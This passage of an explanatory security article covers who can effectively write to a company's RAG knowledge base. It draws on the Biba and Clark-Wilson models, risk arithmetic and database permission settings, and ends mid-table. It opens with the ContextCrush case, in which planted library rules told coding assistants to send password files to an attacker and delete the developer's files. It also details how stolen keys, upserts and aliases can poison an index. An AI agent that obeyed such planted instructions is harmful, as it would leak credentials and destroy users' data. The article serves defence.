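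The researchers named the flaw ContextCrush. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes an attack in which someone registers a library with a GitHub account, puts malicious instructions in the rules field and waits for a developer's assistant to look up the library. In a test, the rules contained instructions to find files that often contain passwords, send their contents to the attacker and then delete files on the developer's machine as a supposed cleanup. A reviewer who read only the library's documentation would not have seen these instructions.

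Noma Labs reported the flaw on 18 February, and five days later Upstash released a fix that included sanitising the rules. Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence of real attacks and called the flaw critical. The security company VulnCheck gave it a lower rating of medium (6.4 out of 10), according to NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The rating assumes an attacker with low privileges, no damage to Context7 itself and high damage to the systems connected to it. A company that checked only the documentation service for damage would therefore miss the attack.

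The invented company has similar fields. Administrators write the assistant's system prompt, a short description of each source, and a table of synonyms so the search treats "vendor" and "supplier" as the same word. Other staff set the labels that mark a document as current or superseded. In all, 25 identities can edit these fields, and 10 of them are new to the list. Any AI agent that can save notes or update documents also needs an entry.

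### People who can hand out rights

The list has to include everyone who can grant a right that leads to the index, such as group owners, SharePoint site owners and the administrators of the company's login system. It also has to include people who can take over an account, such as help-desk staff who reset passwords.

These rights can form chains. At the invented company, a technician can reset the password of the employee who owns the data engineers' group, log in as that employee and add another account to the group. The new account can then change any of the 1 million chunks. To find such chains, the person making the list repeats the same step:

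$$W_{n+1}=W_n\cup G(W_n)$$

Here $W_n$ is the list after $n$ rounds, and $G(W_n)$ is everyone who can grant a right held by an identity on the list or take over that identity's account. The search ends when a round adds nobody new.

A reasonable rule is to list anyone who can gain write access from their own account without another person's agreement. Without some limit, the list could grow to include the cloud provider's staff and anyone able to unlock the server room. The technician stays on the list because nobody has to approve a password reset. An employee who can only request access is left off, as long as someone else actually decides on the request.

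By this rule, 38 identities at the invented company can grant rights or take over accounts. Twenty of them have no other way to change the knowledge base, so a search limited to editors and engineers would have missed them.

### Copies of keys

Anyone who has a program's key can act as that program, so the list should also include everyone who can read a copy of the key. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding and managing leaked credentials, scanned the changes developers made to public code on GitHub during 2025 for its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). It found 28.65 million new passwords, keys and similar credentials, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81%.

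GitGuardian doesn't give a separate total for vector databases. It reports that leaked secrets for the tools around the models, including retrieval and vector storage, grew five times as fast as those for the main model providers. But its examples, Brave Search, Firecrawl and Dify, are tools for searching the web, collecting pages and building AI applications. The closest figure is for Supabase, a hosted database that developers often use for AI projects. It found more than 248,600 leaked Supabase secrets, about eleven times as many as the year before, though many of those databases may have nothing to do with RAG.

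The scanner recognises the formats of keys from particular services and uses machine learning to help classify passwords that have no fixed format. For kinds of secret that often cause false alarms, GitGuardian counts a find only if it judges the first occurrence to be valid. It also excludes repositories with abnormal leak rates, and it reprocessed its data back to 2021 with a better false-alarm filter to make the years comparable. But it added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, so some of the 81% increase may come from better detection.

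These figures count exposed secrets, not attacks, and they don't show how many of the keys allowed writing. They also cover public code, while a thief with a developer's account can read private code as well. Private code may contain secrets more often. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Of the incidents it recorded, 28% were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. If a company's assistant also draws on its Confluence wiki, a key pasted into a page could appear in the assistant's answers.

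Configuration files for AI tools are another place to check for exposed credentials. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public files that set up connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI models to tools and data. It confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. In a separate post about the findings, GitGuardian reported that 14% were login details for PostgreSQL databases. Developers can store a vector index in PostgreSQL, so some of these could have given access to a knowledge base.

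Old keys belong on the list too. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. An engineer who left three years ago may still be able to write to the index with an old key, even if the company closed her personal account on her last day.

One key can also be in many places. GitGuardian analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through software packages and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. The 6,943 infected machines contained 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Of the infected machines, which weren't a random sample, 59% were build machines rather than personal workstations. A company that searched only its developers' laptops for the ingestion key could miss many copies.

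At the invented company, the ingestion key is in a private code repository that 60 employees can read. For 25 of them, the key is the only way to change the knowledge base.

### The invented company's inventory

The table adds up the invented company's effective writers. Many identities can change the knowledge base in more than one way, so the third column counts each identity only in the first row where it appears.

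| How they can change answers | Identities found | New to the list | Running total | What one stolen account could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct write access to the index | 120 | 120 | 120 | Add, edit or delete any chunk |
| Ingestion code, settings and machines | 45 | 15 | 135 | Alter any text on its way into the index |
| Connected folders and wiki pages | 640 | 550 | 685 | Add documents on any subject, and edit or delete those in its own folders |
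| Prompts, labels and search settings | 25 | 10 | 695 | Hide documents or change how the assistant uses them |
| Granting rights or taking over accounts | 38 | 20 | 715 | Gain any of the rights above |
| Reading the ingestion key | 60 | 25 | 740 | Add, edit or delete any chunk |
| Public forum and outside software | No fixed number | Not counted | 740 known | Add false posts or a malicious update |

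The list has grown from 120 identities to 740, and 550 of the 620 additions are people or programs that can edit source documents. The 25 employees who can read the ingestion key are more dangerous. An editor in marketing can add a false page about supplier payments but can't delete the genuine procedure from the finance folder. Those 25 employees can do both, and none of them appears on the index's permissions page.

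The largest number in the table depends mainly on one setting, the list of connected folders. If an administrator added every employee's personal folder to that list, all 2,000 employees would become effective writers at the next sync, but the permissions page would still have 31 entries.

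## Dividing the rights among separate roles

The invented company has found 740 identities that can change its assistant's answers, but it can't revoke all their rights because most of them need to edit documents to do their jobs. It has to decide who can affect an answer about paying suppliers, and who can do so alone. A knowledge base needs parts of two models for this. The Biba model, from the 1970s, keeps untrusted text away from trusted text, and the Clark-Wilson model, from the 1980s, controls how trusted text may change.

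### Biba: keeping untrusted text out of trusted stores

The Biba model is named after Kenneth Biba, who wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) for the US Air Force. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes that many ordinary programs read, but that military logistics would depend on in a national emergency. The system should let almost anyone read the database but very few people change it, which a single secrecy level can't express. Biba therefore proposed a separate integrity level. A file's level depends on how much damage sabotage of it could do, and a program's level depends largely on how far its user can be trusted.

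Suppose the invented company has three levels: 3 for approved payment procedures, 2 for ordinary internal documents and 1 for the public help forum. Under Biba's strict integrity policy, a program $s$ with level $L(s)$ may use a document $o$ with level $L(o)$ only if

$$L(s)\le L(o)\ \text{(to read)},\qquad L(o)\le L(s)\ \text{(to write)}$$

The write rule stops a marketing assistant at level 2 from editing a level 3 procedure. The read rule stops trusted programs from reading untrusted text. If the assistant saves a page called "New process for supplier bank details" in her own folder, the level 3 program that fills the payments index can't read it and so can't copy it into the index. Biba proved that under these rules information never reaches a higher level than it started from, no matter how many programs and files it passes through.

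Levels can also include compartments, which separate areas of work. A marketing director's documents might be as trustworthy as the finance team's, but without the finance compartment she still couldn't write to payment procedures. This suits a company better than a single ranking of trust, because someone who is reliable about advertising isn't necessarily qualified to set payment rules.

The read rule also applies to the service that answers questions. If the service reads a forum post at level 1, it must run at level 1, so its answer is at level 1. A clerk doing level 3 work shouldn't act on that answer, even if the other four chunks in the prompt came from approved procedures. To give her a level 3 answer, the service has to search only level 3 text.

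MITRE's report also describes two less rigid policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. Biba disliked this because a program could lose the right to write to files it needed, and only a restart would restore its level. This is less of a problem for an assistant, which can start afresh with each question. The assistant could also show its final level beside the answer as a warning. Under the ring policy, programs may read anything without losing their level, but must check the text themselves. A company that relies on a filter to catch false passages is in much the same position, and faces the weaknesses found in tests of TRIS, RAGuard and Cordon-MAS.

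One important problem with using the strict policy for a knowledge base is that a document can't move up a level. Every approved procedure starts as somebody's draft, but neither rule provides a way to turn a level 2 draft into a level 3 document, so somebody has to have an exemption.

The company also has to assign the levels correctly, which would be a lot of work for 1 million unrated chunks. Biba's way of rating people is doubtful here too. He argued that someone trusted not to leak information is unlikely to sabotage it, so similar considerations should decide a person's secrecy and integrity levels. This may be true of the employee, but anyone who steals her account also gets her level.

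### Clark-Wilson: changing trusted text only through approved programs

David Clark and David Wilson based their 1987 model on how businesses prevent fraud and error. A bookkeeper normally uses a program that records both sides of a payment, rather than overwriting a balance in the ledger, and someone else checks the books.

In the Clark-Wilson model, only certified programs, called transformation procedures, can change protected data. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. For payment documents, the list might let an analyst run "submit" and the head of accounts run "approve". Neither could write to the index, because only the ingestion program can do that.

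This gives lower-integrity data a way to reach a higher integrity level, which Biba's strict policy lacks. Outside text may enter the protected data only through a certified program that either turns it into valid data or rejects it. The programs must also record each change in an append-only log. Anyone who certifies a program must not have the right to run it. At the invented company, the engineer who approves a new version of the ingestion program therefore couldn't use it to publish a document.

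Clark and Wilson also wanted regular checks that the protected data is still valid. This part of their model fits documents worst. In a bank, yesterday's balance plus deposits minus withdrawals must equal today's balance. *Commercial Security*, a text from Cambridge University, explains that the model assumes business data represents something real. Staff can count the stock, for example, and compare it with the stock list.

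A supplier procedure can't be checked by a physical count, as stock records can. A nightly program can compare each chunk in the index with the approved document and report any difference, which would reveal edits a thief had made directly to the index. But if the head of accounts has approved a false rule about accepting bank details by email, the index will match the approved document and the program won't detect the false rule.

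Certifying the ingestion program is also difficult, because the certifier has to show that it handles every possible input correctly. That might be possible for a small accounting program, but it isn't realistic for a parser that has to read any PDF an employee might save, or for a chunking step that can separate an instruction from its condition. The company can test these parts on sample documents and retest them after each update, but that is weaker than the certification Clark and Wilson had in mind.

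### A role for each task

The table below combines Biba's separate levels with Clark-Wilson's approved programs and divided duties. "Production" means the production index.

| Role | Read | Propose | Approve | Write | Delete | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Documents needed for the job | Changes and deletions in own department | Nothing | Drafts | Own drafts | Nothing |
| Approver | Current and proposed versions in own department | Nothing in this role | Other people's changes and deletions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
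| Ingestion program | Approved documents | Nothing | Nothing | Production | Production, after approval | Nothing |
| Answering service | Production, within the user's reading rights | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Developer | Test copy | Code and settings | Another developer's code and settings | Test copy; production only in an emergency | Test copy; production only in an emergency | Nothing |
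| Administrator | Settings and lists of rights | Changes to rights | Another administrator's proposals | Nothing | Nothing | Roles, once another administrator agrees |
| Auditor | Everything, including logs | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Under a dynamic rule, one person can be both an author and an approver. But the administrator and the auditor must be different people, because part of the auditor's job is to check the administrator.

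Deleting a document needs the same approval as changing one. The ingestion program should delete chunks only when it has an approved request, not whenever a file disappears from SharePoint. Otherwise an attacker could delete the bank-details procedure from the finance folder, and the next sync would remove it from the index. A broken connection could also make the whole folder look empty and cause the sync to remove every document in it from the index.

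The answering service should be the easiest role to restrict, since it never needs to change a chunk. But at the invented company, its account also has to save chat histories in the index's database. Moving the histories to a separate database would let the company make the service's access to the index read-only.

Developers test new parsers and chunk sizes on a copy of the index. They rarely need the real finance documents for this, so the copy can contain invented or public ones, and a thief who gets into it learns less. Sometimes a developer has to repair the production index, for example when a sync stops halfway and leaves only part of a procedure in it. She then requests write access for two hours, gives a reason and waits for a colleague to agree. The system logs the request and removes her access when the time is up. An approver still reviews the repair afterwards, because otherwise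 developers could use emergency access to avoid approval.

The right to grant access is the one most likely to let someone get around the table's other restrictions. MITRE pointed out in its report that on Multics, a shared computer system, anyone who could modify a directory could give themselves access to the files in it. Removing an administrator's write access therefore achieves little if she can restore it herself, which is why the table requires a second administrator to agree to each grant. The log should also be kept where neither administrator can alter it.

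Under this arrangement, the 93 people with direct write access to the invented company's index lose their permanent rights. Most of the 27 program accounts become read-only or lose access altogether. The backup job can no longer restore an old copy over the current index without approval.

### Amazon Q: a build token that could write

In July 2025, an attack on Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code, showed how much damage a program's excessive rights could do. The case didn't involve a knowledge base, but the program with those rights, like an ingestion program, took in material from many people and turned it into something customers used.

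AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token in the settings of CodeBuild, the company's build service. According to a companion AWS bulletin (2025), CodeBuild could automatically build code that outsiders had proposed for a project. The attacker used this to run code that copied the service's memory, which contained the token.

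Because the token had write permission, the attacker could add malicious code to the project's repository. The release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, which went out to customers. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the version and released 1.85.0.

No access control stopped the attack at any stage, but a syntax error protected the customers. AWS said the malicious code did not execute successfully. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains more precisely that the code did run when the extension started, but the error made its call to Amazon Q's command-line tool fail.

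A read-only token would have been nearly useless to the attacker, since the repository was already public. CodeBuild uses repository credentials for more than reading, for example to set up automatic builds, so some projects may need broader rights. AWS advises reviewing write permissions and revoking them "unless absolutely necessary". It also warns that code in a build can access anything the build environment can.

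The invented company's ingestion program faces a similar risk, because its parser opens files from hundreds of editors and from a public forum. A parser isn't supposed to run what it reads, so an attacker would need to find a bug in it first. But if the parser runs with the ingestion key in its memory, that one bug could give the attacker write access to the whole index. In a safer design, the parser has no key and passes plain text to a much smaller program, which checks for approval and then writes to the index.

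Excessive rights of this kind can remain at a company that has just dealt with them. ITPro's *An AWS CodeBuild vulnerability could’ve caused supply chain chaos* describes how researchers at the security company Wiz found another weakness in AWS's build settings. They kept creating GitHub bot accounts, thousands in all, until one got past the filter that limited who could start a build. This gave them the credentials of an automation account with administrator rights over several AWS repositories, including private ones. AWS (2026) reported that it had changed credentials, audited its other open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

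### What official guidance asks for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, wrote the best-known security guidance specifically for RAG stores, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. OWASP recommends fine-grained access control, strict partitions between datasets, and accepting data only from trusted and verified sources. It also recommends labelling data when combining sources, auditing the knowledge base for poisoning, and keeping logs that nobody can alter.

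All of this is compatible with the role table but leaves out much of what the table is for. OWASP recommends partitions to stop one group of users from accessing another's data, and the logs it recommends cover retrieval, so they might not show who changed a chunk. OWASP acknowledges that poisoned data can come from insiders, but it doesn't separate the right to read from the right to write or suggest that an author and an approver be different people. A company could follow the guidance closely and still let any one of 120 identities rewrite the bank-details procedure.

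The older *Mitigating Security Risks in Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) LLM Applications* (Huang, 2023) recommends different access levels for different roles, but it also doesn't say which roles should be able to write.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of LLM security risks in August 2026. Vector and embedding weaknesses fell from eighth to ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The security vendor Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the entry's scope hasn't changed.

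General security standards match the role table more closely. A company that already follows NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, can file the split between author and approver under AC-5 (separation of duties), the read-only answering service under AC-6 (least privilege) and the developers' temporary rights under CM-5 (restrictions on who may change a system). In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries issued guidance on AI data security. It covers data used to operate AI systems as well as data used to train them, so it applies to knowledge bases.

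### Splitting the store by level of trust

OWASP's partitions can also protect integrity if the company divides them by who may write to each one. The invented company could split its 1 million chunks into three collections: 3,000 from approved payment documents, 900,000 from other internal documents and 97,000 from public pages. When the clerk asks about new bank details, the assistant would search only the payments collection.

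Now only the 12 identities that can edit the finance folder, rather than all 640 document editors, can influence the clerk's answer by saving a document. A stolen marketing account can still add a page with a score of 0.86 to the general collection, but the search for her question doesn't include that collection.

Each collection needs its own ingestion account, with write access to that collection only. If a single account filled all three, someone who took it over through a malicious forum page could also write to the payments collection. Labels alone separate the collections only weakly, because if "payments" is just a metadata field in one large index, anyone who can edit that field can move a false chunk into the protected group.

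The split makes search results worse in some cases. The guide for new staff, which supplied the clerk's chunk that scored 0.81, belongs to human resources, so it is in the general collection. After the split, the chunk that scored 0.72 replaces it in the prompt, leaving only one chunk that mentions phoning the supplier. The answer should still be right, but if a thief alters the procedure, no other chunk in the prompt will contradict the false version.

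Searching both collections and taking the best five results would bring back the staff guide, but it would also rank the false marketing page first. The company could instead copy the relevant passage of the guide into the payments collection. Someone would then have to update both copies whenever the rule changed, and an outdated copy can mislead a clerk even without an attacker.

The assistant also needs a way to recognise payment questions. If it sends 5% of the 200 daily payment questions to the general collection, ten answers a day will come from text that any of hundreds of people could have written. Sending every doubtful question to the payments collection would be safer, but an employee asking who supplies the office coffee might get no useful answer. How much the split lowers answer quality depends on the company's documents and questions, so the company should test real questions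 with and without the split before switching.

Three collections also take more upkeep than one, because each needs its own permissions, syncs and backups, and somebody has to decide where each new document belongs. A collection for each department would limit how much an attacker could reach with one stolen account, but more questions would need text from two collections. For most companies, it probably makes sense to start by separating the few subjects where a wrong answer costs money or endangers someone, and leave the rest together.

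### How much fewer writers help

A simple calculation shows why reducing the number of writers matters. Assume that each account has a 1% chance of compromise in a year and that the accounts are independent of each other. The 1% is only an assumption to make the comparison possible, not a measured rate. With $n$ accounts that can each write alone, and a yearly chance $p$ for each, the chance that a thief gets at least one is

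$$P_{\text{one}}=1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of the 120 identities with direct write access has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one is stolen is $1-0.99^{120}$, or about 70%. The chance of poisoning is lower, since many thieves would want something else from the account. But in most years, at least one thief would be able to poison the index.

Suppose the company reduces the 120 to six people who can obtain write access to production: four developers who handle emergencies and two administrators. If each can switch on the access alone, the chance falls to $1-0.99^6$, or about 5.9%. If any two of the six must act together, a thief needs at least two accounts, so the chance of exactly one compromise comes off as well:

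$$P_{\text{two}}=1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

For six people, this is about 0.15%, or one year in nearly 700. The figure slightly overstates the risk because it includes cases where the company dealt with the first theft before the second happened.

Requiring two people isn't enough if too many people qualify. If any two of the original 120 could approve each other's changes, the chance would still be about 34%. The result also depends heavily on the assumed 1%. At 3% a year, the risk with six sole writers rises from 5.9% to 17%. The risk with two of six rises from 0.15% to 1.2%, more than eight times as high, because the thief has to succeed twice and each success is three times as likely.

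The bigger problem is the assumption of independence. Real accounts often fail together:

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a thief can write |
|---|---|
| 120 people or programs, each able to write alone | 70% |
| Any two of the 120 | 34% |
| Six people, each able to write alone | 5.9% |
| Any two of the six, all independent | 0.15% |
| Any two of the six, but two of them use the same laptop | 1.1% |
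| Any two of the six, but they all receive the same phishing emails | 1.1% |
| Any two of the six, but one other administrator can reset their passwords | 1.1% |

If both accounts are used on the same laptop, malware on it captures both logins, so stealing two accounts takes the thief no more effort than stealing one. In the calculation, the chance that this laptop is compromised is 1%, the same as for a single account.

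The phishing case assumes one convincing campaign every ten years, with a 10% chance that each of the six people falls for it, and no risk in other years. Each person's average risk is still 1% a year, but all of that risk now falls in the campaign year, when a thief has an 11% chance of getting at least two accounts. That averages 1.1% a year, nearly eight times the figure for independent compromises.

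An administrator who can reset all six passwords can log in as any two of the account holders. A thief who steals the administrator's account can therefore give both approvals, so the rule that two people must agree prevents almost nothing the thief wants to do.

The ingestion program causes the same difficulty. It has to write without a person present, so its key works alone. If that key also has a 1% chance of theft, the total risk is again about 1.1%, even with six careful and independent people. The shared laptop, the administrator and the ingestion key together would bring the total to about 3%, half the risk of six sole writers. So once the company requires two people, it should focus on whatever can still act alone. For example, it could require the six to approve from separate devices and keep the ingestion key out of the code repository that 60 employees can read.

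Password resets need the most urgent attention. The inventory found 38 identities that can grant rights or take over accounts. If all 38 could still take over the accounts of the six, the chance that a thief could write to production would be about 32% a year.

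## Setting and testing the permissions in databases and cloud services

In the role table, the ingestion program may write to the production index and the answering service may only read it. These rules take effect only once someone sets them in the database that holds the index, and some databases can enforce more of the table than others. PostgreSQL, an open-source database, can let an account add chunks without letting it change or delete any. Pinecone, a hosted database for embeddings, grants those three rights together, and a new key gets all of them unless its creator chooses otherwise.

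The table compares these two with Qdrant, an open-source vector database that a company can run itself or rent, and Azure AI Search, Microsoft's managed search service. PostgreSQL needs the pgvector extension, which adds a column type for embeddings. Each chunk is then a row in an ordinary table, so the usual table permissions apply.

| | PostgreSQL with pgvector | Pinecone | Qdrant | Azure AI Search |
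|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Manuals for versions 14 to 19 (18 is current) | API version 2026-07, changelog to 7 October 2026 | Undated, covers features up to version 1.18 | Undated |
| Read without writing | Yes | Yes, but not on the two cheapest plans | Yes | Yes |
| Add without overwriting | Yes | No | No | No built-in role |
| Write without deleting | Yes | No | No | No built-in role |
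| Administer without writing chunks | No, owners can restore their own rights | Yes, but the role can delete whole indexes | No | Yes, if the service accepts only roles |
| Narrowest level for write access | Row or column | Project | Collection | Index |
| What the default allows | A new account gets nothing, a table's owner everything | A new key can read and write everything in its project | When self-hosted, anyone who can reach it can do anything | An admin key can do anything |

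These differences don't matter for authors and approvers, who work on documents and need no account on the index.

### Three PostgreSQL roles for the payments table

PostgreSQL calls every account a role. Suppose the invented company stores each of its three collections as a separate table. For the payment documents, an administrator would run these commands:

```sql
CREATE ROLE kb_owner NOLOGIN;
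CREATE ROLE payments_ingest LOGIN;
CREATE ROLE answers_reader LOGIN;

CREATE SCHEMA kb AUTHORIZATION kb_owner;
-- Acting as kb_owner, the administrator now creates the table kb.payments.

GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA kb TO payments_ingest, answers_reader;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE ON kb.payments TO payments_ingest;
GRANT SELECT ON kb.payments TO answers_reader;
```

The first role owns the table and can't be used to log in. An administrator switches to it only for jobs such as adding a column. begriffs open source's *Privileges*, a text copy of a chapter in the version 18 manual, explains that only the owner of a new table or a superuser (an account exempt from permission checks) can initially do anything with it. The owner is normally whoever created the table. If the ingestion program created it, which is the easiest way to start a project, the program is the owner and the grants above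 don't restrict it.

Revoking an owner's rights doesn't solve this, because owners can always grant those rights back to themselves, according to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the same chapter for version 17.9. PostgreSQL 17's reference for the GRANT command adds that nobody can grant the right to drop a table or alter its definition. That right belongs to the owner and to members of the owning role.

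The ingestion role needs SELECT, the right to read, because updating or deleting particular chunks requires reading existing values to find them. An account with DELETE but not SELECT couldn't delete a particular chunk, but it could still empty the table. The commands leave out TRUNCATE, which empties a table in one step, and TRIGGER, which would let the program attach code that runs at every write.

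The last grant matters most at the invented company, where the assistant's web application currently has write access. Suppose the application has a flaw like the one CodeWall reported in Lilli, and an attacker uses it to send a command that rewrites the bank-details procedure. PostgreSQL checks the rights of the role that opened the connection, which here is `answers_reader`. That role has no UPDATE right, so the database returns "permission denied for table payments" and the procedure stays unchanged. The attacker may still be able to read every chunk in the table, so the flaw still needs fixing.

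The application saves chat histories over a second connection, with a different role, to a separate database. An attack like the one on Lilli would probably come through this second connection, so its role must have no rights on the chunks either.

Functions can still get around the reader role's limits. According to the PostgreSQL 14 manual, a "security-definer" function can reach data that its caller can't, because it runs with its owner's rights. If `kb_owner` owns such a function that updates chunks, an attacker might change the procedure by calling it through the reader's connection. PostgreSQL lets every role run a new function by default, so the administrator should revoke that right for any function that writes.

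PostgreSQL can also limit writing by row, which would be useful for the 900,000 chunks in the general collection. These commands confine marketing's ingestion program to marketing's own chunks:

```sql
ALTER TABLE kb.internal ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY marketing_rows ON kb.internal TO marketing_ingest
  USING (department = 'marketing')
  WITH CHECK (department = 'marketing');
CREATE POLICY assistant_reads ON kb.internal FOR SELECT TO answers_reader
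  USING (true);
```

The USING condition determines which existing rows the program can see and change, and WITH CHECK determines what a row may contain afterwards. Together they stop the program from relabelling a marketing page as a finance document. Without the second policy, the table would look empty to the assistant. Row policies don't apply to TRUNCATE, which is another reason not to grant that right.

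### The same roles in the other products

The next table shows settings for the roles that need access to the index. It uses each product's own names.

| Role | PostgreSQL | Pinecone | Qdrant | Azure AI Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion program | SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE on one table | DataPlaneEditor in one project | "rw" on one collection | Search Index Data Contributor on one index |
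| Answering service | SELECT | DataPlaneViewer | "r" on the collections it searches | Search Index Data Reader |
| Developer in an emergency | Temporary membership in the ingestion role | Temporary DataPlaneEditor | "rw" token that expires after two hours | Temporary Search Index Data Contributor |
| Administrator | Membership in the owning role | ProjectOwner | Admin key | Owner |
| Auditor | SELECT | ProjectViewer | Read-only key | Search Index Data Reader |

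The administrator's row only partly matches the role table, which gives administrators no right to write chunks, because a member of PostgreSQL's owning role, a Pinecone project owner and anyone with Qdrant's admin key can all write them. The company has to restrict this access outside the database, for example by keeping the admin key in a password vault that opens only when two administrators agree.

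Pinecone's main limitation is that its roles apply to whole projects, according to its *Projects overview*. A company can divide an index into namespaces, but a key that can write to one namespace can write to all the others in the project. The invented company would therefore need a separate project, with its own keys, for each of its three collections.

Pinecone's *Create an API key* (2026) lists six roles for a key and gives new keys the ProjectEditor role by default. A program using a key with that role can change every chunk in the project and delete its indexes and backups. On the free Starter plan and the $20-a-month Builder plan, the web console offers only the "All" permission, according to Pinecone's *Manage API keys*. A company on those plans could put its own small program between the assistant and Pinecone. That program would hold the key and let the assistant only run searches.

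Qdrant offers finer control but takes more setup. Qdrant's *Security & Access Control* warns that a self-hosted instance starts with no authentication and accepts connections on every network interface. The company first has to set an admin key, and can then issue tokens, which are signed text strings that state what their holder may do and when they expire. The holder of a token with "rw" on the payments collection can add, overwrite and delete chunks there. They can't delete the collection itself, but they can delete its snapshots, the saved copies that a company would use for a rollback. The company should therefore keep some copies where the ingestion program can't reach them.

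Azure AI Search accepts keys by default, and roles if an administrator enables them. According to Microsoft, an admin key gives full rights over the service and its contents, and a query key gives the right to search. Both are strings of 52 random characters and both allow searches, so a developer who pastes an admin key into the answering service by mistake won't see the error. Microsoft recommends moving from keys to roles. A role covers every index on the service by default, but an administrator can limit it to one index, according to Microsoft's *Connect to Azure AI Search using roles*.

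### Keys that bypass the roles

A company can set up all these roles correctly and still have an old key that bypasses them. In PostgreSQL, superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute bypass every row policy, and table owners normally do too. An owner can choose to be subject to the policies. This guards against mistakes but not against a thief with the owner's rights, who could turn row security off.

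Azure AI Search has a similar problem during a move from keys to roles, when many companies will want the service to accept both. If a request contains both a key and proof of the user's identity, the service uses the key. Suppose the invented company gives a developer the reader role but leaves an admin key in her script. She can still rewrite the index, although the list of roles shows her as a reader. The company can fix this by making the service accept only roles once every program has switched to them.

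In Qdrant, anyone who has the admin key can create valid tokens without contacting the server, so the server can't provide a complete list of them. A token that doesn't state an access level gets full management rights. Replacing the admin key cancels all the tokens signed with it. Servers that share a Qdrant database also communicate through an internal port that no key protects, so the company has to block all other access to that port.

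According to Pinecone's *Manage roles and access*, an account or key has the combined permissions of all its roles. Adding the viewer role to a key that already has the editor role therefore has no effect, and somebody has to remove the editor role to make the key read-only. Older pod-based indexes don't support these roles and always give project members read and write access to the data.

### Inserts that overwrite

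In many vector databases, an account that can only "add" chunks can also replace genuine text, because the command for adding is an upsert, which inserts a new entry or replaces the one with the same identifier. Pinecone's *Upsert records* (2026), for example, states that a new value for an existing identifier overwrites the old one.

Suppose the chunk with the instruction to phone the supplier has the identifier "bank-details-2". If a thief uploads a false chunk under the same identifier, it replaces the genuine one, and the index still has exactly 1 million chunks. The thief can find the identifier with any Pinecone key that can read the data, because such a key can also list identifiers.

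PostgreSQL treats adding a row and overwriting one as separate actions. A plain INSERT fails if the identifier already exists. INSERT with ON CONFLICT DO UPDATE overwrites the existing row and also requires the UPDATE right, according to the manual for PostgreSQL 19, which is still a release candidate. Rasheed (2026), in *Mention all SELECT privileges required by INSERT ... ON CONFLICT*, clarified that every form of ON CONFLICT also requires the right to read the columns used to detect the conflict.

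The company could use this to give the ingestion program only SELECT and INSERT, and store each new version of a chunk as a new row. A thief with the program's key then couldn't destroy the old text, which would make recovery easier. But if the assistant always searches the newest version of each chunk, the thief could still change its answers by adding a newer version.

### One key in two programs

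Ingestion and answering often share a key, because a developer who creates one key for a prototype can use it for both without errors. The answering service then has the ingestion program's write access. At the invented company, a key that can write to the index would be stored both on the web server that receives every employee's questions and in the repository that 60 employees can read.

The company should create two new keys, including a read-only one for the answering service, switch each program to its own key, and then delete the old one. Adding a read-only key without deleting the old key isn't enough, because the old key still works and copies may remain in backups and configuration files. Deleting a Pinecone key immediately disables every program that still uses it and can't be undone, so it's worth checking for forgotten programs first. Self-hosted Qdrant has accepted two admin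 keys at once since version 1.17, so a company with several servers can change keys without an interruption, but it has to reissue all its tokens.

### Changes behind the index

Azure AI Search can fill an index from Blob Storage, Microsoft's file storage service. According to Microsoft's instructions, the search service only needs permission to read the files. People with the Storage Blob Data Contributor role can change those files, and the next indexing run copies their changes into the index, even if they have no role on the index itself. The same applies to an S3 bucket behind an Amazon Bedrock knowledge base. For payment documents, only the program that publishes approved versions should be able to write to the storage.

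Microsoft's instructions also describe how to carry storage permissions over into the index, so that people find only documents they may open. This only filters what people can read, but someone reviewing the settings could easily mistake it for a control on poisoning because it uses the same role names.

On 29 September 2026, Pinecone (2026) introduced namespace aliases. An alias is a fixed name that an administrator can point at one namespace and later at another, which makes it easy to replace a whole collection at once. An attacker could copy the payment chunks into a new namespace, change one sentence and redirect the alias to the copy. A program that compares the original namespace with the approved documents would find no difference, because the original chunks are unchanged. Qdrant also has aliases, but a token for one collection can't change them. The company should test which of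 its Pinecone keys can redirect an alias.

### Testing each identity

Settings can look right and still allow a forbidden change, so a tester has to attempt one. The safest place to do this is a copy of production with the same permissions. PostgreSQL's standard tool for copying a single database leaves out the roles, and a copy in a new Pinecone project needs new keys. The tester should therefore compare the copy's permissions with production's before starting, or the results will apply only to the copy.

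The tester then logs in as each identity and attempts each action on a harmless chunk in the payments collection. These are the results the role table requires:

| Attempt | Answering service | Payments ingestion | General ingestion | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
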